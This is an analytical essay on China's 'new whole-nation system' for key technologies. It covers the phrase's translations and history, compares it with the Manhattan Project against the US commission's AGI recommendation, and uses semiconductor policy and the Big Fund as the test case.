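# China's "new whole-nation system" and the claim that China runs a Manhattan Project for AGI

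## The Chinese phrase and its English translations

The new whole-nation system (新型举国体制, *xinxing juguo tizhi*) is the Chinese Communist Party's term for how it wants the state, companies and research bodies to work together on technologies that China cannot yet make itself or hopes to lead in. English-language writers often call it China's "whole-of-nation system". In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress but cannot make policy, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at any mental task. Some American writers and officials take the Party's language as a sign that China is already mobilising for AGI. How much the phrase influenced the American recommendation is open to dispute, as is whether the activity behind it resembles a Manhattan Project. Both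 questions depend partly on what the phrase means, and it has at least half a dozen English translations.

### The words and the official formula

新型 (*xinxing*) means "new-type" or "new-style". 体制 (*tizhi*) means a system in the institutional sense, the standing arrangement of who decides, who pays and who answers to whom, and can refer to a political or an economic system. The word between them, 举国 (*juguo*), is harder to translate. It means the whole country. On its own, the character 举 usually means to lift or raise, but before "country" or "world" it means "entire". A Chinese newspaper can write of 举国 celebration or 举国 mourning without implying any industrial or military effort, and none of the phrase's six characters means "mobilise". 国 can mean the country, the nation or the state, so an English translator has to pick one.

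The Party also has an older term, 举国体制, without "new", for the state-led concentration of resources behind China's nuclear weapons and its Olympic teams.

The Party's most formal version of the phrase specifies what the system is for and the kind of economy it operates in. On 6 September 2022 Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, chaired a meeting of the Central Commission for Comprehensively Deepening Reform, a senior Party body that approves institutional changes. The commission adopted a guideline whose title, as given in Xinhua's *习近平主持召开中央全面深化改革委员会第二十七次会议强调 健全关键核心技术攻关新型举国体制 全面加强资源节约工作* (2022), contains the full phrase 社会主义市场经济条件下关键核心技术攻关新型举国体制, literally a new whole-nation system for tackling key core technologies (关键核心技术) under the conditions of the socialist market economy. "Socialist market economy" is the Party's name for an economy that runs largely on markets under state direction.

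The verb in the formula is 攻关, which literally means to storm a fortified pass. Official translators soften it to "achieve breakthroughs". *Whole-of-Nation Innovation* (Groenewegen-Lau, 2024), a policy brief on Chinese science policy, quotes the five-year plan for 2021–25 as making the system part of "the battle for key and core technologies". The formula does have the martial tone that English readers hear in it, but they mostly attribute that tone to a word other than 攻关.

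China Daily's *每日一词∣关键核心技术攻关新型举国体制* (2022), a bilingual vocabulary note, reprints the official Chinese summary of the guideline. Under the system, government, market and society are to work together, planners are to target a number of fields and tasks that bear on industry, the economy and national security, and companies are to be the main innovators. The summary also calls for centralised, unified leadership by the Party's Central Committee and for an authoritative system of decision and command (权威的决策指挥体系). That last item is missing from the English report of the same meeting, Xinhua's *Xi stresses improving system for achieving breakthroughs in core technologies in* (2022), which does mention the market and companies. A translation can omit the state's role as easily as the market's. As Asia Times noted, the authorities did not publish the guideline itself, so outsiders have little more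 than its title and a summary.

The phrase "key core technologies" narrows the scope less than it first appears to. *Decoding China's Technology and Industrial Policy* (Naughton, Xiao and Xu, 2024) traces how the category has grown. In 2006 "core technologies" meant a few things that China had not mastered and could not buy abroad. Since the trade and technology war with the United States broke out in 2018, officials have widened the category to include anything whose foreign supply might stop, fields where China already has an edge, such as electric vehicles, and fields it hopes to lead, such as AI. Government agencies keep their own internal lists, but there is no unified public catalogue. Groenewegen-Lau counts around 50 technologies in the reconstruction by Naughton and colleagues. He thinks these are too many, in areas too large, for the state to be concentrating resources effectively,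 and he found no public evidence of a shortlist of top priorities.

Xi applied the phrase to AI in April 2025, when he told the Politburo that China should use the system's strengths in developing AI, according to Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025). Six months later, the CPC Central Committee issued its guidance for the next five-year plan. In its sentence on the system, *Recommendations of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2025) lists integrated circuits, industrial machine tools, high-end equipment, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing as examples. It discusses AI in a separate passage on digital development, which does not use the phrase.

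### The English versions

The Party translates the phrase as "new system for mobilizing resources nationwide". This wording appears in the 2025 recommendations and, as quoted by China IP Law Update, in the official translation of Xi's report to the 2022 Party congress. Xinhua, the state news agency, has used "the resources" in place of "resources".

Academic and think-tank writers tend to stay closer to the Chinese. Naughton and colleagues write "new-style whole-of-nation system", as does Groenewegen-Lau, while Schindowski, Groenewegen-Lau and Zenglein (2026) use "new-type" instead of "new-style" in *Industrial Policy and Technology Linkages*. *How Xi's 'New National System' Centralizes Innovation to Counter Tech Containment*, an explainer by Johnson published by the Jamestown Foundation, a US research group, uses "new national system". The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET)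 at Georgetown University departed from these versions with "new structure for leveraging national capabilities" in its translation of Xinhua's Chinese report on the April 2025 Politburo session, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025).

| English version | Who uses it | What it adds | What it drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| "whole-of-nation system" | Naughton and colleagues, for the older system; Groenewegen-Lau, as shorthand ("approach") | Nothing | "New", and with it the contrast with the Mao-era model |
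| "new-style whole-of-nation system" | Naughton and colleagues; Groenewegen-Lau | Nothing | Nothing from the short Chinese phrase |
| "new national system" | Johnson | Nothing | "Whole"; the result could describe almost any national institution |
| "new structure for leveraging national capabilities" | CSET, translating Xinhua | A purpose: putting capabilities to use | "Whole" |
| "new system for mobilizing resources nationwide" | CPC Central Committee; Xinhua, with "the resources" | "Mobilizing" and "resources" | Little; "nationwide" stands in for 举国 |

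None of the five translations alone conveys the technologies or the market economy. Official translators usually mention the technologies elsewhere in the sentence.

CSET's version, "leveraging national capabilities", is the mildest and the hardest to recognise. A reader who saw it in one document and "whole-of-nation" in another would have no reason to suspect that both translate the same six characters. When Stanford's DigiChina project collected specialists' comments on the Politburo session in its *Forum*, the editor had to add a note connecting the translations. The note also gives "new whole state system", a translation from a 2022 academic article that takes 国 to mean the state. A whole-state effort could be limited to ministries and government laboratories, while a whole-nation one has to extend beyond the state. The 2022 summary suggests the broader meaning, since it includes the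 market and society alongside government and gives companies the main role in innovation.

The word "mobilizing" comes from Beijing. The Party has an old slogan about socialism's ability to 集中力量办大事, literally to concentrate strength and do big things. China Daily's vocabulary note gives the official English as the ability to "mobilize resources to accomplish major initiatives". The note uses "mobilize" to translate two Chinese expressions, neither of which contains the Chinese word for it, 动员. *Xi calls for key tech breakthroughs* (Cao, 2022), a China Daily news story, reports that Xi called on the nation to mobilise "all" its available resources, though the Chinese summary has no "all" in it. A commentary on CGTN (2023), the state broadcaster's website, used the phrase "mobilizing nationwide resources". An American who reports that China is mobilising the whole country's resources for technology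 may only be quoting the Chinese government's English.

The translations also differ in smaller ways, such as tone. The official translation of the 2025 recommendations pairs the system with "unconventional measures". The unofficial translation in Geopolitechs' *China's plan for the next five years (2026–2030)* uses "extraordinary measures", which sounds much more like an emergency.

### Is "whole-of-nation" a mistranslation?

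The English translations don't exaggerate the Chinese phrase. 举国 means "the whole nation", and "new-style whole-of-nation system" is about as close as English can get. Chinese scholars are no more restrained. A 2024 Chinese journal article has the English title *The New-Type System of Nationwide Mobilization* and describes the system as a "task system" through which the political leadership means to transform the country. Chinese academics and state editors repeatedly use this language of all-out effort, which counts against the argument that Americans invented it.

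The better complaint is that the qualifiers are missing, but translators are only partly to blame, because the Party drops them too. *新型举国体制的新特征、运行逻辑与关键落实机制* (张 and 白, 2025) cites the 2022 congress report with only the phrase "improve the new whole-nation system", while the report's official English version adds the goal "to make key technological breakthroughs". Xi also used the phrase without qualifiers when he spoke about AI in April 2025. Chinese officials can fill in the rest from memory, but most foreign readers can't.

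English readers are most likely to miss what "new" means. Naughton and colleagues set out three contrasts with the old system. The old system pursued a handful of top-priority items such as nuclear weapons and missiles, while the new one covers a few extremely high-priority projects and a range of medium-priority ones. The old organisation was strictly top-down, whereas the new one also allows looser groupings, including consortia that companies lead. Planners once allocated everything, but the state now relies on contracts, long-term supply agreements and rewards for hitting targets. Naughton and colleagues regard the new system as less extreme than the old, and say this lets it spread much further through the civilian economy.

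Chinese explanations are similar. 张 and 白 list five mechanisms that would make the system work, including letting the market allocate resources. In Global Times' *China eyes mobilizing nationwide resources for breakthroughs in core tech* (2022), the economist Tian Yun said that under the planned economy a "national system" often meant nationalising private business, whereas now state, private and even foreign companies would work together. In the same article, Hu Qimu, a researcher at a steel-industry institute, proposed relying on the state for breakthroughs in chips and on the market for manufacturing them.

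Much of this describes intent and comes from state media or from scholars explaining official policy, so it is weak evidence of how money and orders actually flow. Outside specialists disagree about how much the phrase describes. Schindowski and colleagues put it among the "abstract slogans" under which China buries its actual industrial policy schemes. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher writing in the DigiChina forum, takes it as a real and fairly modest strategy, in which the government gives strong support but accepts that the market has to deliver the breakthroughs. Johnson insists that the system is "not a new label for central planning" and describes its market side at some length, but concludes that it is, among other things, "a doctrine of national mobilization". Restoring the qualifiers therefore doesn't settle the argument, because a careful reader can take them all into account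 and still see mobilisation.

In English, to "mobilise" resources can mean merely to gather them, as a charity does, or to put a country on a war footing. Readers tend to assume the second meaning when the word appears next to "Manhattan Project". China does have a system for war mobilisation, but it has a different name. In testimony to the Commission, Thorne (2024) described the national defence mobilisation system, through which officials track data on the country's resources, may requisition civilian assets in a crisis and can draw on militias. Nothing in the published summary of the 2022 guideline gives anyone such powers over chip designers or AI laboratories.

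"Whole-of-nation" is also a stock phrase in English, like "whole-of-government", for any effort that involves more than a single ministry. Small Wars Journal's *ALLFARE* (2026) has "China's Whole-of-Nation Strategy" in its title, but that wording alone doesn't show a connection to 新型举国体制. When an American document calls China's AI effort "whole-of-nation", the phrase may be a translation of the Party's term, or it may just mean that the effort is big. Showing that the Chinese phrase influenced the document requires stronger evidence, such as a citation, the Chinese characters or a close paraphrase of the official formula.

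### What made the Manhattan Project distinctive

Politicians have called for a Manhattan Project on energy, cancer and cybersecurity, so the term is at least as loose as "whole-of-nation". But the original wartime project had five specific features that distinguished it from an ordinary large research programme: one objective, one command, a crash timetable, secrecy, and a concentration of money and people.

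The Manhattan Project aimed to build an atomic bomb that the United States could use in the Second World War. Scientists did not know which route to the explosive material would work, so the project pursued several at once, enriching uranium by competing processes at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and making plutonium in reactors at Hanford in Washington State. A government can therefore back many technical approaches and still pass this test, provided they all serve one goal. AGI is an awkward goal of this kind because it is harder to tell whether it has been achieved than whether a bomb works. AGI usually means AI that matches or exceeds humans across essentially all cognitive tasks, but definitions vary, and the Chinese term 通用人工智能 (*tongyong* AI) can mean either AGI or merely general-purpose AI.

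The US Army ran the Manhattan Project. Brigadier General Leslie Groves took charge in September 1942, with authority over sites, contracts, supplies and security. Private companies did much of the work, and DuPont built and ran the Hanford reactors. The comparison can therefore hold even though China's system includes private firms, though commentators on both sides sometimes write as if it can't. It matters more whether anyone has the kind of authority over those firms that Groves had over DuPont. The closest thing to this in the official formula is the "authoritative system of decision and command" in the 2022 summary, which on paper applies to key core technologies in general.

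The first nuclear test took place in July 1945, less than three years after Groves's appointment. To move that fast, the Army started building full-scale plants before anyone had shown that the processes inside them would work, and it accepted the resulting waste.

The US government hid the Manhattan Project's existence from the public and nearly all of Congress, and most of the workers did not know what they were making. China's 2022 guideline is much less secret. The authorities withheld the text, but Xinhua announced the title the same evening.

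The US Army's official history, Vincent Jones's *Manhattan: The Army and the Atomic Bomb* (1985), puts the Manhattan Project's cost at about $2 billion in the dollars of the time and its peak workforce, in mid-1944, at nearly 130,000. Most of those people were construction workers. The plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford accounted for most of the cost, and Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, for only a few per cent.

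## From weapons programmes and Olympic sport to Party doctrine, 1950s to 2023

China once ran a programme much like the Manhattan Project. In the mid-1950s its leaders began a crash effort to build nuclear weapons, long-range missiles and satellites. Chinese writers now call this effort "Two Bombs, One Satellite" (两弹一星). The Soviet Union withdrew its experts in 1960. Two years later the Party leadership put all the projects under a new body, the Central Special Commission (中央专委), chaired by Premier Zhou Enlai. China tested an atomic bomb in October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, and launched its first satellite in April 1970.

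Groenewegen-Lau points out that the new whole-nation system refers back to this history. The older term is also associated with Olympic sport, which suggests something quite different about what the Party is trying to do.

### The bomb and the Olympic team

Tai Ming Cheung directs the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC), which has published much of the English-language research on this subject. His *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development* (2025) lists selectivity first among the attributes of the Mao-era model. China was poor, so only a few projects that the leadership thought vital to national security received serious funding. The leadership could also mobilise people, materials and institutions for those projects. The fragmented bureaucracy got in the way, but such drives were easy to justify when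 war seemed close.

Of the five features that set the Manhattan Project apart, the Chinese programme clearly had single command, haste, secrecy and concentration. Its objective was slightly broader, covering missiles and satellites as well as bombs, and it lasted much longer. It also lacked the American project's industrial scale. Cheung finds that most of the original work was in research and development, and that China produced few strategic weapons in the Mao years.

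The Chinese scholars Li and Yu (2023) also make the comparison in *新型举国体制建设中如何借鉴发达国家经验*, an article on what the new whole-nation system can learn from developed countries. They name the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme as foreign examples of the old system, and see three things in common with China's own examples: one clear goal, a person or organisation plainly responsible for it, and spending not limited by economic cost.

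Li and Yu then argue that China's past offers few models for the *new* system, and look to the United States for some. Their first example is the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a federal programme from 1988 that helps small manufacturers modernise through a network of 51 centres. Another is Manufacturing USA, a set of 16 research institutes that start with federal money matched by partners and must eventually support themselves. Neither resembles the crash weapons programme that the phrase "new whole-nation system" might suggest. Li and Yu do insist that the mission comes first and that market logic should not constrain how the state allocates resources, so they aren't describing laissez-faire. Their paper is a single academic article and doesn't bind the Party.

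The Olympic system starts from the bottom up and becomes top-down later. Local programmes train large numbers of athletes, who compete at the grassroots and then in successive rounds of national selection. The state funds the system and cares about the result, but Groenewegen-Lau stresses that it leaves daily organising and refereeing to trusted partners. He thinks this is the better way to understand the technology system. Exports take the place of medals, because a firm that sells well abroad has proved itself to customers whom Chinese officials could not influence. At home, Beijing lets companies such as Apple and Tesla sell in a controlled setting and watches how much market share leading Chinese firms can take from them. Beijing relies on these tests partly because it distrusts local data on local firms' quality.

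Naughton, Xiao and Xu (2023), in *The Trajectory of China's Industrial Policies*, follow the phrase's sporting sense and translate it as "new national team". They also find it ambiguous. A national team is selected from the whole country, and in principle nobody is excluded, but after selection everyone else is a spectator. In 2023 they thought there was too little evidence to say whether the Party had a designated team in mind or mainly wanted the country to feel involved.

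A foreign analyst will look for different evidence depending on which precedent seems closer. If the bomb is the model, there should be a very short list of goals, an office with the power to override other claims on resources, and state commitment before anyone knows what will work. If Olympic sport is the model, there should be many contenders, much duplication, and state backing that arrives late, after competition has shown which contenders are good. A successful company with generous government support fits both models, so it does little to show which one applies. The order of events is more informative, because in the Olympic model success comes before most of the support.

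Chinese definitions of the whole-nation system often cover both weapons programmes and Olympic sport. Ye Hang, an economist at Zhejiang University of Finance and Economics, defines the old system by national will, mobilisation of the whole people, pooled resources and breakthroughs at key points. His examples include the bomb, competitive sport, the Korean War and a thrift campaign of the early 1950s. This definition is so broad that readers can't infer how a given programme works from the label alone.

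### Older than the technology war

The bomb model lost its privileged place after 1978, when Deng Xiaoping turned the country towards economic growth. The government cut funding for strategic technology so far that even the well-known 863 programme, a high-level research scheme, ran on what Cheung calls a shoestring budget. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the leadership revived weapons development with the secretive 995 programme, which worked on anti-ship ballistic missiles, anti-satellite weapons and stealth fighters. The government returned to the model for civilian technology in 2006, with a fifteen-year science plan that funded sixteen megaprojects (重大专项), centrally funded national programmes, each for a named field. Naughton (2021) writes in *The Turning Point* that they started small and that their funding rose rapidly when the global financial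 crisis hit at the end of 2008.

The "new" whole-nation system grew up around these megaprojects. The phrase was in use by 2011, earlier than the dates given by many accounts (2019) and by Ye (September 2022). HUST, the Huazhong University of Science and Technology, traces the idea to one of its professors, Zhong Shuhua, who proposed a "whole-nation system for science and technology" in September 2008 and published a long paper on it the next year. Some of his colleagues worried that it would take Chinese science back to central planning, and he wrote further papers to reassure them. The government's list of economic reform tasks for 2010 included a whole-nation system for technological innovation. In June 2011 the science ministry's megaproject office invited Zhong to a seminar it held in Shanghai on the *new* whole-nation system. HUST may overstate its professor's influence, but the dates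 are specific and an official document supports them.

That document is the national science and technology plan for 2011–15. Its chapter on megaprojects calls for a new whole-nation system "under the conditions of the socialist market economy" that joins government, industry, universities, research institutes and users. Most of the formula that the Party later made famous was therefore already in an official plan in 2011. The chapter covers chips, mobile networks and machine tools, but also the clean-up of rivers and lakes, genetically modified crops, new medicines and the prevention of AIDS and hepatitis. The water programme alone was meant to produce more than 300 key technologies. Officials were applying the phrase to public health and pollution years before Washington restricted chip sales, so it is hard to argue that they coined it for a technology war.

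The phrase then moved up the hierarchy. Li and Yu find it in the decisions of a 2015 Central Committee plenum, which referred to using the system's advantages under market conditions. In February 2019 Xi Jinping met the team behind Chang'e-4, the first spacecraft to land on the far side of the Moon, and called the mission a vivid example of the search for a new whole-nation system. That October, a Central Committee plenum adopted the goal of building such a system for key core technologies. Naughton and colleagues note in their 2024 brief that this gave the goal the highest authority a Chinese policy can have.

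Naughton, Xiao and Xu also counted how often the terms appeared in official Chinese media from 2002 to 2022. The old phrase surged between 2008 and 2011 and then faded. They attribute the surge to propaganda about how state-owned companies had handled the financial crisis. But Beijing also hosted the Olympics in 2008, and the count doesn't separate sport from industry. Use of the new phrase rose sharply from the end of 2019, and the two together became more common than at any earlier time in the period.

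The later steps mostly added urgency and institutions. In late 2020 the Party wrote the system into its proposals for the 14th Five-Year Plan (2021–25). In May 2021, according to Meng and Pan, Xi told an assembly of leading scientists that the state must fully play its role as organiser of major innovation. Cheung thinks the pandemic delayed the rollout until September 2022, when Xi's reform commission adopted its guideline. In his report to the Party congress the following month, Xi repeated the call to improve the system.

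2019 matters because the phrase became Party doctrine about technologies that foreigners might cut off. In 2011 it had described a way to manage sixteen research programmes. Officials promoted the new doctrine as conflict with the United States grew. Johnson is right that the confrontation sharpened its purpose, although the phrase is older.

The 2022 guideline did not make the system's purpose entirely clear. Foreign writers usually assume that it is meant to address bottlenecks, the imported technologies whose loss would hurt China most, and many Chinese scholars agree. But Naughton, Xiao and Xu quote the commission's meeting as emphasising basic frontier research and technologies where China could gain a first-mover advantage. The same month, the state newspaper *Economic Daily* said the task was both to fix weaknesses and to capture the high ground. Officials apparently had not chosen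 between catching up and getting ahead, or did not feel they had to.

### Markets, firms and venture capital

An official magazine article from 2020, which Cheung draws on, gives a practical reason for bringing more organisations into the new system. A nuclear weapon or an aircraft engine belonged mostly to one industry, so planners could assign it to a single research organisation. Quantum computing and AI cut across many fields, so a project needs a team from several of them. The article's example is Chang'e-4, for which organisers took research bids from outside the space industry, hoping to cut costs and bring in new ideas.

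The other reason is that the new system is meant to reduce the burden on the state budget by drawing in private capital. Johnson writes that the Party counts private firms, local governments, state policy banks and even venture capital as "social resources" (社会资源). It aligns them with its goals through political incentives and the design of institutions. In the official account he summarises, companies help shape and carry out national strategy, and evaluators consider whether anyone can use a technology as well as whether it works.

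In 2023 Naughton, Xiao and Xu judged that the essential meaning of the whole-nation system hadn't changed. They thought the talk of markets might be "spin" to make people less nervous about a return to planning while the government extended its control. In their March 2024 brief, they took the market mechanisms more seriously. The two views are compatible, because a government can use contracts and still direct far more of the economy than it did before.

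### How the parts fit together

Officials deliberately keep the general descriptions abstract. One of the better-documented cases is the "3C Smart Manufacturing Innovation Consortium", which the private phone maker Xiaomi launched in Beijing in the summer of 2022. (The three Cs are computers, communications and consumer electronics.) Naughton and colleagues call it the first national-level innovation consortium (创新联合体).

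The process starts with defining a problem. One method is the open challenge (揭榜挂帅, literally "take down the notice and assume command"), in which the state and industry list technical problems, provide funding, and invite research organisations to work on them. Because industry helps choose the problems, companies should want the solutions. This is meant to fix what Chinese policymakers call the "two layers" problem, in which universities produce papers and patents that companies don't want, while companies leave basic research to the state.

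The next step is to form a consortium to do the work. It has a lead organisation, usually a company, and a coordinating body. Its members agree to specific technical targets, with contractual obligations and rewards. Xiaomi brought in more than 40 partners, including Tsinghua University, the Institute of Software at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the state-owned operator China Telecom. In principle, the researchers learn early what a production line needs, and the company can start turning their results into products sooner.

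National laboratories work earlier in the chain, on basic research and early high-technology work that isn't yet tied to a product. By mid-2023 the government had approved eleven. They belong to what the Party calls the "national strategic science and technology forces", along with more than a thousand national research institutes, the top research universities and leading technology companies. Naughton, Xiao and Xu expected planners to assign research tasks to the public bodies, contract out trial production and scaling up to firms, and leave much of the local coordination to high-tech parks, though they called this a hypothesis.

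Megaprojects supply central money and a national goal. The first sixteen helped to produce the BeiDou navigation satellites, Huawei's 5G equipment and the C919 airliner. Groenewegen-Lau notes that a military research organisation supervised BeiDou, a state-affiliated think tank supervised 5G and a state-owned company supervised the C919, so even the successes had no common chain of command. Officials announced fifteen more megaprojects in the science plan for 2016–20 and added one on AI in 2017. Naughton, Xiao and Xu calculate that only four of these later sixteen dealt with areas where China depended on imports, while the other twelve were in fields where it hoped to lead.

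Xiaomi's consortium isn't typical, because central or local governments start most consortia and then bring in an organisation to lead them. Cheung counts two dozen at the central level, under the agency that oversees state-owned companies. State-owned companies lead these, and private firms are among the members. A state agency decides to create each of these elite consortia, on a subject such as carbon fibre or electronic components, and puts a company in charge. Local bodies in provinces and cities have set up thousands of looser ones, mainly for commercial reasons. The Party's system thus includes, under the same name, a small number of consortia that are something like the bomb model and far more that are something like the Olympic model.

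### Has China concentrated its resources?

If the new whole-nation system worked as the bomb programme did, it should have a few overriding priorities. Groenewegen-Lau found no public shortlist, and the other gaps he reports also suggest that the system lacks such priorities. Chinese commentators rarely discuss which technologies should come first, how many the country can concentrate on, or who should take charge of each. There is also no public list of the people or bodies responsible, and no clear set of institutions for the "national teams". He adds that research funding, investment, publications and patents show no clear prioritisation. That would be stronger evidence than the missing shortlist, but his brief states the result in a sentence and doesn't set out the analysis.

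The figure of about 50 technologies, which he takes from Naughton, Xiao and Xu, is an estimate based on two published lists, not a count of official targets. The first list came from a 2018 newspaper series in *Science and Technology Daily* on 35 technologies for which China depended on foreigners, from lithography machines to the bearings in tunnelling equipment. The second was a set of 38 "disruptive" technologies from a think tank of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, with AI and quantum information near the top and farming on salty soil and the 3D printing of smart textiles further down. From these lists, they guessed that China would "probably" end up with around 50 organisations, each built around a technology. The estimate is reasonable, but it covers only the number of teams, not how much money or authority each would get.

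A list of 50 could still contain only one or two real priorities. Naughton, Xiao and Xu found some evidence of this when they compared the 2021–25 science plans of five rich provinces and cities (Shanghai, Beijing, Guangdong, Jiangsu and Zhejiang). All five named integrated circuits among the urgent weaknesses to fix, and no other technology appeared in every plan. Only Shanghai named AI. They call chips "undoubtedly the top immediate priority". This qualifies Groenewegen-Lau's finding, because officials may have no formal shortlist, but by 2022 they plainly cared more about chips than about most other things.

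Local government also makes it harder to concentrate resources. When hundreds of ambitious local governments receive the same signal, they can mobilise a lot of money without concentrating it. SCCEI's *Mapping Two Decades of China's Industrial Policies*, a summary from Stanford's centre on the Chinese economy, reports research by Fang, Li and Lu which found that cities often copy one another's choice of industries to support, and that firms in the "follower" cities end up with lower revenue, profits and productivity.

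The opposing case rests on who is in charge. Johnson describes a system in which Xi and the Central Committee set the missions, ministries coordinate them, and companies, laboratories and universities carry them out. His short explainer draws largely on Party publications, so it mainly shows how the Party wants the system to work.

Cheung's case is stronger because it concerns institutions that exist. In March 2023 the Party created the Central Science and Technology Commission, which replaced four government coordinating groups, including one that the premier had chaired. Its tasks include choosing national strategic missions and major research projects, and directing the national laboratories. The science ministry became the commission's permanent office, began managing the new whole-nation system, and gave up other duties, such as running high-tech industrial zones. In June 2024 the public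 learned that Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee and Xi's former chief of staff, headed the commission. Cheung writes that the leadership of Chinese science has come "almost full circle" back to its Cold War form.

That is a real tightening, and it qualifies the market language of the official formula. But the new commission differs from Zhou Enlai's in important ways. It oversees a far larger and more commercial research system, and two other bodies handle most military technology and civil-military projects. Cheung could identify only one ordinary member, the minister of natural resources, which led him to suspect that the membership is large and inclusive, like that of a committee that coordinates ministries. General Groves had a narrower job and more direct power over the people who carried out the work.

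Cheung makes the strongest case for tighter command, yet in his account selectivity stopped being a core feature of the Chinese model around the turn of the century, and an ambition to become strong across the board replaced it. The two dozen central consortia fit this account, since their fields include industrial software, machine tools, computing networks, new energy, advanced materials and carbon capture. On this evidence, the Party had centralised its control over technology policy by 2023 without narrowing its goals. Cheung and Groenewegen-Lau disagree less than they first appear to, since Cheung is mainly describing authority and Groenewegen-Lau is mainly describing resources. Their agreement is slightly weaker evidence because Cheung, Naughton and Groenewegen-Lau have all published through the same institute and draw on some of the same material.

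Secrecy limits all of this. The government never published its science plan for 2021–35, which would have detailed the megaprojects. It also never published the national science plan for 2021–25, so Naughton, Xiao and Xu had to work from provincial plans. The head of the Chinese Academy of Sciences revealed in 2020 that the academy kept an internal list of bottleneck technologies. Consortia led by national laboratories almost never get publicity. A foreigner who searched Chinese publications in 1963 for a shortlist of priorities would presumably have missed the bomb programme, so the lack of a public list in 2024 is weak evidence that no list exists. Secret projects also tend not to produce patents or papers, so data on those have the same weakness.

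An organisation chart can show that the Party gave a commission the power to concentrate resources, but only budgets, staffing and orders to particular companies would show that the commission had used it. The commission had held three full meetings by the start of 2024, and the government did not announce the first. In July 2024 the science minister said the commission had approved several major national projects. Cheung found only one that the government had made public, a project on deep geology and mineral resources.

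## The system in semiconductor policy, 2014 to 2026

Semiconductors are the best place to look for that kind of evidence, because officials treated them as the most urgent weakness to fix, and journalists and analysts have learned a fair amount about the money and people involved. If the new whole-nation system has produced anything like the old bomb programme, it has probably done so in this industry.

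### Why chips suit the system

A chip contains billions of switches called transistors, and manufacturers make chips more powerful largely by fitting in more of them. One of the hardest steps is lithography, in which a machine uses light to print circuit patterns onto a silicon wafer. Lee (2026), in *Can China’s chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*, describes the two main types of machine. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, and the better "immersion" models focus it through a thin layer of purified water. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light, which prints finer patterns in fewer steps. A factory can print quite fine patterns with DUV by printing a layer several times, but each extra pass adds chances for misalignment and defects, so more chips are faulty. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial maker of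 EUV machines, and it has never sold one to a customer in China.

EUV lithography is a very clear target for planners because ASML has already proved that it works, and a copy can be tested by whether a factory can make good chips with it. China's dependence on foreign machines is also easy to measure. The Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, the chapter of its 2024 report that contains the AGI recommendation, cites an estimate that Chinese companies made only about 1 per cent of the country's lithography tools. China had imported 444 lithography machines from the European Union in five years.

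Markets also handle this kind of project badly. A chip factory won't risk its output on an unproven machine, and a toolmaker can't improve the machine until a factory uses it. Chinese experts made a similar case to Global Times in September 2022. Fu Liang, a technology analyst, said that small firms lacked the capital, research ability and risk control to build lithography machines, and that nobody could verify the technology until the government mobilised the whole industrial chain. Hu Qimu, the steel-institute researcher, added that two companies sometimes took three to five years to agree on a technical partnership, which he thought too slow given the pressure from abroad.

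### The Big Fund and who pays for it

The central government set up the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund, in 2014. It mostly takes stakes in chip companies instead of giving grants, so in principle it can make a profit. The first phase raised about 139 billion yuan and the second, in 2019, about 204 billion. The third phase, in May 2024, raised 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion), slightly more than the first two combined.

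According to the Commission, six state-owned investors provided a third of the third-phase money, and other state-owned companies and the Ministry of Finance also contributed. The new system is supposed to reduce the burden on the state by attracting private capital, but there is little sign of private capital in this phase.

Provinces and cities also spend heavily on chips. The Commission puts total state-led investment since 2014 at more than $150 billion, or $197.5 billion if the third phase is all new money. The first figure is a March 2024 Economist Intelligence Unit estimate of central and provincial support. The Commission got the second by adding the money that the third phase had just raised, which the fund had barely begun to spend.

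Even the smaller figure is several times the cost of the Manhattan Project ($2 billion, or a little over $30 billion in today's money). But the Chinese money has gone to a whole industry over a decade. The Commission names fifteen provinces and cities with their own chip subsidies. It also cites a forecast that China would open 26 new chip factories between 2022 and 2026, most of them to make "legacy" chips, the older, simpler kind used in cars, appliances and medical devices.

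Duchâtel, Šebok and Chang (2025), in *Semiconductors*, call this arrangement "market-driven but state-commanded". Local governments invest like venture capitalists and firms compete hard, while central officials watch the results and consolidate the winners into national champions. This is close to the Olympic model. Duchâtel and colleagues report that many Chinese analysts regard the resulting overcapacity as deliberate, a temporary inefficiency that weeds out weak firms and leaves globally competitive ones. This may be true, but it is hard to test, because officials can claim afterwards that almost any factory's failure was part of the plan. Duchâtel and colleagues also think the strategy has recently become more centralised, as Beijing tries to get designers, manufacturers and packagers across the country to work like a single company.

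### Failed projects, arrests and Wu Jinglian's warning

Some of the waste does not look strategic. Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor (HSMC), founded in 2017, planned to invest about 128 billion yuan in a factory for advanced chips. The company bought an ASML machine, held a ceremony for its arrival and then mortgaged it to a bank. The local government took over HSMC in 2020 and dismissed the remaining staff the next year, before the factory had made any chips.

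Tsinghua Unigroup, a conglomerate whose chip businesses the Big Fund had backed, defaulted on its bonds in late 2020. In May 2025 a court gave Unigroup's former chairman, Zhao Weiguo, a suspended death sentence for corruption. The Party's anti-corruption agency had also announced investigations in July 2022 into Ding Wenwu, who ran the Big Fund, and Lu Jun, a former head of the firm that managed the fund's investments.

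The economist Wu Jinglian, one of the best-known advocates of China's market reforms, warned against such a campaign before most of these failures came to light. In April 2018 the US government banned American companies from supplying the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE, and some Chinese commentators called for an all-out effort on chips. Wu said the slogan of developing the chip industry "at any cost" was dangerous, and worried that the trade dispute would strengthen the case for more state power over the economy.

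Chinese critics disagree about what goes wrong. Wu blamed the state's readiness to spend without limit. The experts in Global Times were more worried about private investors, who put profit ahead of technology and might use chip research to collect windfalls. HSMC fits both views, since private promoters ran the project and an eager local government supported it. However, CSET researchers quoted by the Commission found that most government guidance funds, which mix state and private capital, fall short of their ambitions because of unrealistic goals, bureaucracy, poor management and a lack of market discipline.

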